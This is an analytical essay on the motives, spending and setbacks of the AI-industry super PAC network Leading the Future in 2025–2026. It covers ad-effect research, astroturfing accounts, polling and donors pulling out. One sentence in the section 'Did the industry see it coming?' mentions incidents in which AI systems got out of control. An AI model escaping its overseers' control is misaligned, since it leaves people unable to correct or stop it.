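Super PACs choose candidates partly because those candidates are likely to win, so comparing spending with results cannot show how much effect the ads had. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by choosing at random who receives a message.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and visits to voters' homes. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect in a general election was zero. Most voters already prefer one party, and a leaflet doesn't change that. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to decide.

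Television ads seem to have a slightly larger effect. In 59 survey experiments using ads mainly from the 2016 presidential race, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found that the average ad changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, 2020). John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied election results from 2000 to 2018 and found that ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones (*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, 2022). The ads worked mainly by persuading people rather than by getting more of a party's supporters to vote.

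Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says a super PAC's spending can decide who runs a viable campaign and who wins a close race. The research makes this more plausible for Gober than for Graham. Gober was in an open primary where every candidate was a Republican, and one group paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. Graham ran under a party label that most voters already had an opinion about, in a very bad year for that party. Ads can also matter in a primary like Bores's, but the two AI networks and Bloomberg's group were all advertising there at once, so their effects would have partly cancelled out.

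A threat from the network is therefore most credible before a primary, which is usually the only election that politicians in safe seats have to worry about.

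## Whether the spending was a response to expected public anger

In the network's first months, its founders mostly seemed to be trying to stop state AI laws with methods taken from the crypto industry. They named AI safety advocates as their opponents and said little about voters. The network's publicity work is better evidence that it worried about public opinion, but much of the known work dates from 2026, when people were already angry.

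### Three explanations

Some critics think tech companies went into politics because they knew they had lost the public. In *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, the economist Paul Krugman writes that the tech industry was right to see the Biden administration's rules as "a harbinger of more regulation to come", because the public "had lost faith". Tech Policy Press' *The Tech Money Machine*, which draws on the experience of the reform group Issue One, says that "when meaningful oversight gains momentum, the money surges." Neither piece is about Leading the Future, and companies may spend heavily against a bill even when the public isn't angry.

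Others see the spending as ordinary lobbying. The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in August 2025 that the network's aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* calls its tactics and staff "straight out of the playbook pioneered by crypto", and Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* made the same comparison in February 2026. At the launch, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz described the network in friendlier terms, as part of the firm's long-term strategy of backing lawmakers who favour technology, according to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*.

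The remaining explanation is that Leading the Future was fighting the AI safety movement, the researchers and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want laws to prevent one. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the day of the launch that one of the group's stated goals was to counter "doomer" voices. Quiroz-Gutierrez named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as two of the people whose arguments the group would try to answer. Both won the Turing Award for their work on AI and have since warned about its dangers.

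A donor could have all three motives. But they lead to different expectations about what the network would do.

| | Whom it would attack | What it would tell the public | What it would do as anger grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against voters | Politicians who campaign on jobs, data centers or children | Reassurance on those subjects, from early on | Spend more |
| Ordinary lobbying | Sponsors of unwelcome bills | Little, apart from ads to put pressure on Congress | Compromise on the bills |
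| Fight with the safety movement | Safety advocates and their allies in office | That "doomers" are wrong or dangerous | Carry on as before |

The network's targeting of Bores fits the last two rows better than the first. Bores was known for the RAISE Act, but the network did not target Micah Lasher, who supported both that law and a moratorium on data centers. Data centers became the subject that angered voters most.

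### What the founders said

The "vast force" in Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto's August 2025 statement more likely refers to advocates and legislators than to the public, although the phrase alone suggests the public. They accused this force of trying to "prevent the American worker from benefiting" from AI, which makes ordinary Americans its victims.

In later statements, Leading the Future's representatives also described the public as supportive or did not mention it. Newsio reported that in November 2025 Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, claimed "broad public demand for congressional action". In April 2026 advocacy organizations wrote to Democrats urging them to refuse the network's support, citing Americans' worries about rising costs, harm to children, jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few companies. According to Axios, Moffatt and Vlasto were meanwhile presenting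 their policies as necessary for the economy and the race against China. Politico profiled the pair that July under the headline "Big Tech's Money Men Don't Care About the Backlash".

None of this proves much, because a lobbyist has good reason to claim public support even when he fears the public. Private messages are usually better evidence of motive, and reporters have obtained a few. Leamer told Transformer by text on May 3, 2026, that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt only with Moffatt and Vlasto. The passages published in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* discuss who pays and who decides, but don't mention voters.

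OpenAI and the network deny what Leamer wrote. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions.

The network changed its policies in a way that suited OpenAI. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, after it had passed. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against the man who co-wrote it. An organization whose main purpose was to defeat the safety movement would be very unlikely to do this, but a lobby might, particularly as OpenAI had begun to say that these state laws could become the model for a federal one. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators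 Network, had opposed both measures, so the network's two main funders no longer seemed to want the same thing.

### Build American AI's publicity

Attacking one legislator can frighten others, but it does not make voters less angry. If enough voters care about an issue, someone else will run on it, and politicians will start to fear the voters more than the ads. A group that expected this would try to change people's minds early, and far outside the districts where it had candidates. Publicity aimed at the general public is therefore better evidence than the campaign against Bores that the spending was a response to expected public anger.

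Some work on public opinion was planned from the start. The launch release, reprinted by Georgia CEO, listed "grassroots engagement" and countering "anti-innovation narratives" among the nonprofit side's duties. But the nonprofit's first large campaign, in November 2025, used $10 million of public advertising to lobby Congress to override state laws. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Leamer was at the White House shortly before President Trump endorsed the same policy that month.

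An influencer campaign revealed in May 2026 best fits the explanation that fear of public opinion drove the spending. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, described it in Wired after she was offered money to join. Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete quotes her account. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign for Build American AI, said the goal was to shift public debate subtly. The agency said it reported directly to Vlasto.

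Even so, the videos were about China and did not address complaints about jobs or electricity bills. Changing the subject can be a way to calm people, but also to win support for light regulation, and the industry had been using the same argument about China in Congress since 2025.

In April 2026, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" against critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform, that a vendor had used it without permission, and that it had dropped the vendor.

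In June, Johnston and Lorenz connected the nonprofit Build American AI to two accounts on X that pretended to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people worried about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. One John Doomer post showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind anonymous accounts, but said they were not a "core part" of its strategy. Politico later called John Doomer a "strawman" for what the network thought its opponents believed.

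These accounts fit best with the fight against the safety movement. A fake extremist might make people think less of AI safety campaigners, but would not reassure families whose power bills had gone up. If vendors really acted alone, the accounts are also weaker evidence of what Moffatt, Vlasto and their donors wanted.

The candidate ads are weak evidence of motive. The Texas Tribune found that the ad for Chris Gober in Texas did not mention AI; the closest it came was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". This omission could mean that the sponsors knew AI was unpopular, but Fairshake also left crypto out of its ads when most voters had no strong feelings about it.

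### When the public turned

Americans were worried about AI well before the launch. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the others felt both equally. The concerned share had risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, two years before the network existed, and had hardly changed since.

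In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and developing AI quickly even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose faster development. The margin is large, but people can choose safety in a survey without giving up anything, and many who do so will never vote on the issue.

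The industry's reputation had been falling for longer than that. Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, quotes a Brookings study which found that confidence in tech companies had dropped more than confidence in any other type of institution. So the founders had plenty of reasons to expect trouble in the summer of 2025, but there is no good evidence that they acted on them.

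The anger that changed votes came later, and data centers caused much of it. By November 2025 they were becoming a national flashpoint, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025). The coalition, which is separate from Leading the Future, represents chip makers, energy companies and data center operators. It launched with a message about American jobs and a promise to push back against growing scrutiny of the industry, which is roughly what a response to public anger would look like. Leading the Future's data center committee started advertising almost a year later.

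By 2026 some Republicans who had welcomed the industry were turning on it. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas complained that developers had started building without working with the state or local governments. "They got the backlash they deserve," he said, in an interview quoted in The Daily Wire's *Did Republicans Embrace Big Tech Billionaires Just As America Turned Against Them?*

In November 2026, voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. The measures are stronger evidence than the polls because voters were making an actual decision. However, they come from places where opponents were organized enough to get a vote, and people can object to a data center's noise and power use without having an opinion on AI.

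### Did the industry see it coming?

Two of the network's critics think it did not expect the public's anger. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge in October 2026 that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Hashim reached a similar conclusion that month, writing with Irwin in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that the network had "failed to read the political tea leaves". In their view, the network could have foreseen that year's series of incidents in which AI systems got out of control, and the public reaction to them. Yet it had committed itself to overriding state laws without an equal federal standard, a position that had become untenable.

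This does not quite rule out a defence against voters, since people can expect hostility and still misjudge how much there will be. The spending pattern is stronger evidence against that motive. A fund meant to hold off public anger should have spent more as the anger grew, but this one moved its money into safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin see this as straying from the mission, but lobbies also commonly support likely winners to gain access to them.

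The founders also seem to have misjudged the safety movement. They began opposing it before it had a large super PAC and, according to Hashim and Irwin, did not expect the other side to raise so much money, some of it from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic's gifts support regulation, which complicates any account in which AI companies spend to escape it. Its opponents say that this is self-interest too. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different charge in a Politico interview, saying that Anthropic's approach would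 leave one San Francisco laboratory in control of the technology and of who benefits from it, according to the summary in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks that same month. He said that startups were among the company's most important customers, and that SB 53, the California law it had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers the claim about small rivals well, but is less complete on competition between the largest companies, since a company that markets itself as careful may gain when the law makes care more important. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks, so Anthropic's advantage over them is probably small.

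If Sacks is right, rival companies are funding both networks to get the rules that suit them, and the lobbying explanation also accounts for Anthropic's spending. It does not explain why OpenAI employees gave money to fight a super PAC that their own president had funded.

### The donors retreat

OpenAI's staff had been complaining about Leading the Future for months. Part of the problem was that people in Washington did not distinguish the network from the company. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices would say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wanted. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the network. Lehane had already told reporters that he disliked some of the network's tactics.

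On June 1, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that OpenAI had never given to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had donated personally, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said that advocacy groups should not use "tactics like astroturfing", which means passing off paid messages as the views of ordinary people. Build American AI made its admission about the anonymous accounts a few days later.

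Greg Brockman also backed down. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. Ten days after the post, he told staff in a Slack message that they had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt "terrible" about the distraction. The message was not public until The New York Times reported it on September 30. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that the network had told the newspaper in February to expect the second gift by the end of March. The money was therefore late before the May meeting, so staff pressure may not have been the only reason it never came.

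Brockman did face pressure from OpenAI's staff. In July, according to Stan, some of them promised a joint gift of over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, one of the super PACs opposing Leading the Future. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits them with Brockman's decision. Guardrails Alliance does too, but it also gives some credit to critics outside the company. AI researchers are scarce, and a company that angers them can lose them to a competitor. They are also very unlike a populist movement, and the donors had not been preparing for a revolt by their own engineers in 2025.

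The network lost other support in October. Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, told Politico that Conway regretted giving to it. The network's filing for July to September showed no new donations.

Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, reported on October 5 that Altman had admitted the industry's political spending had failed. In the Politico interview, Altman said that putting money into politics would not make the public feel better about AI, that many people in the industry would not listen to criticism, and that he no longer gave to candidates himself. He judged the spending by its effect on public feeling, which is the right test if it was meant to defend the industry against voters. But Altman was not one of the network's donors, and he was speaking after a year in which public feeling had become the industry's main political problem. Brockman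 and Andreessen may have had a narrower test in mind when they donated.
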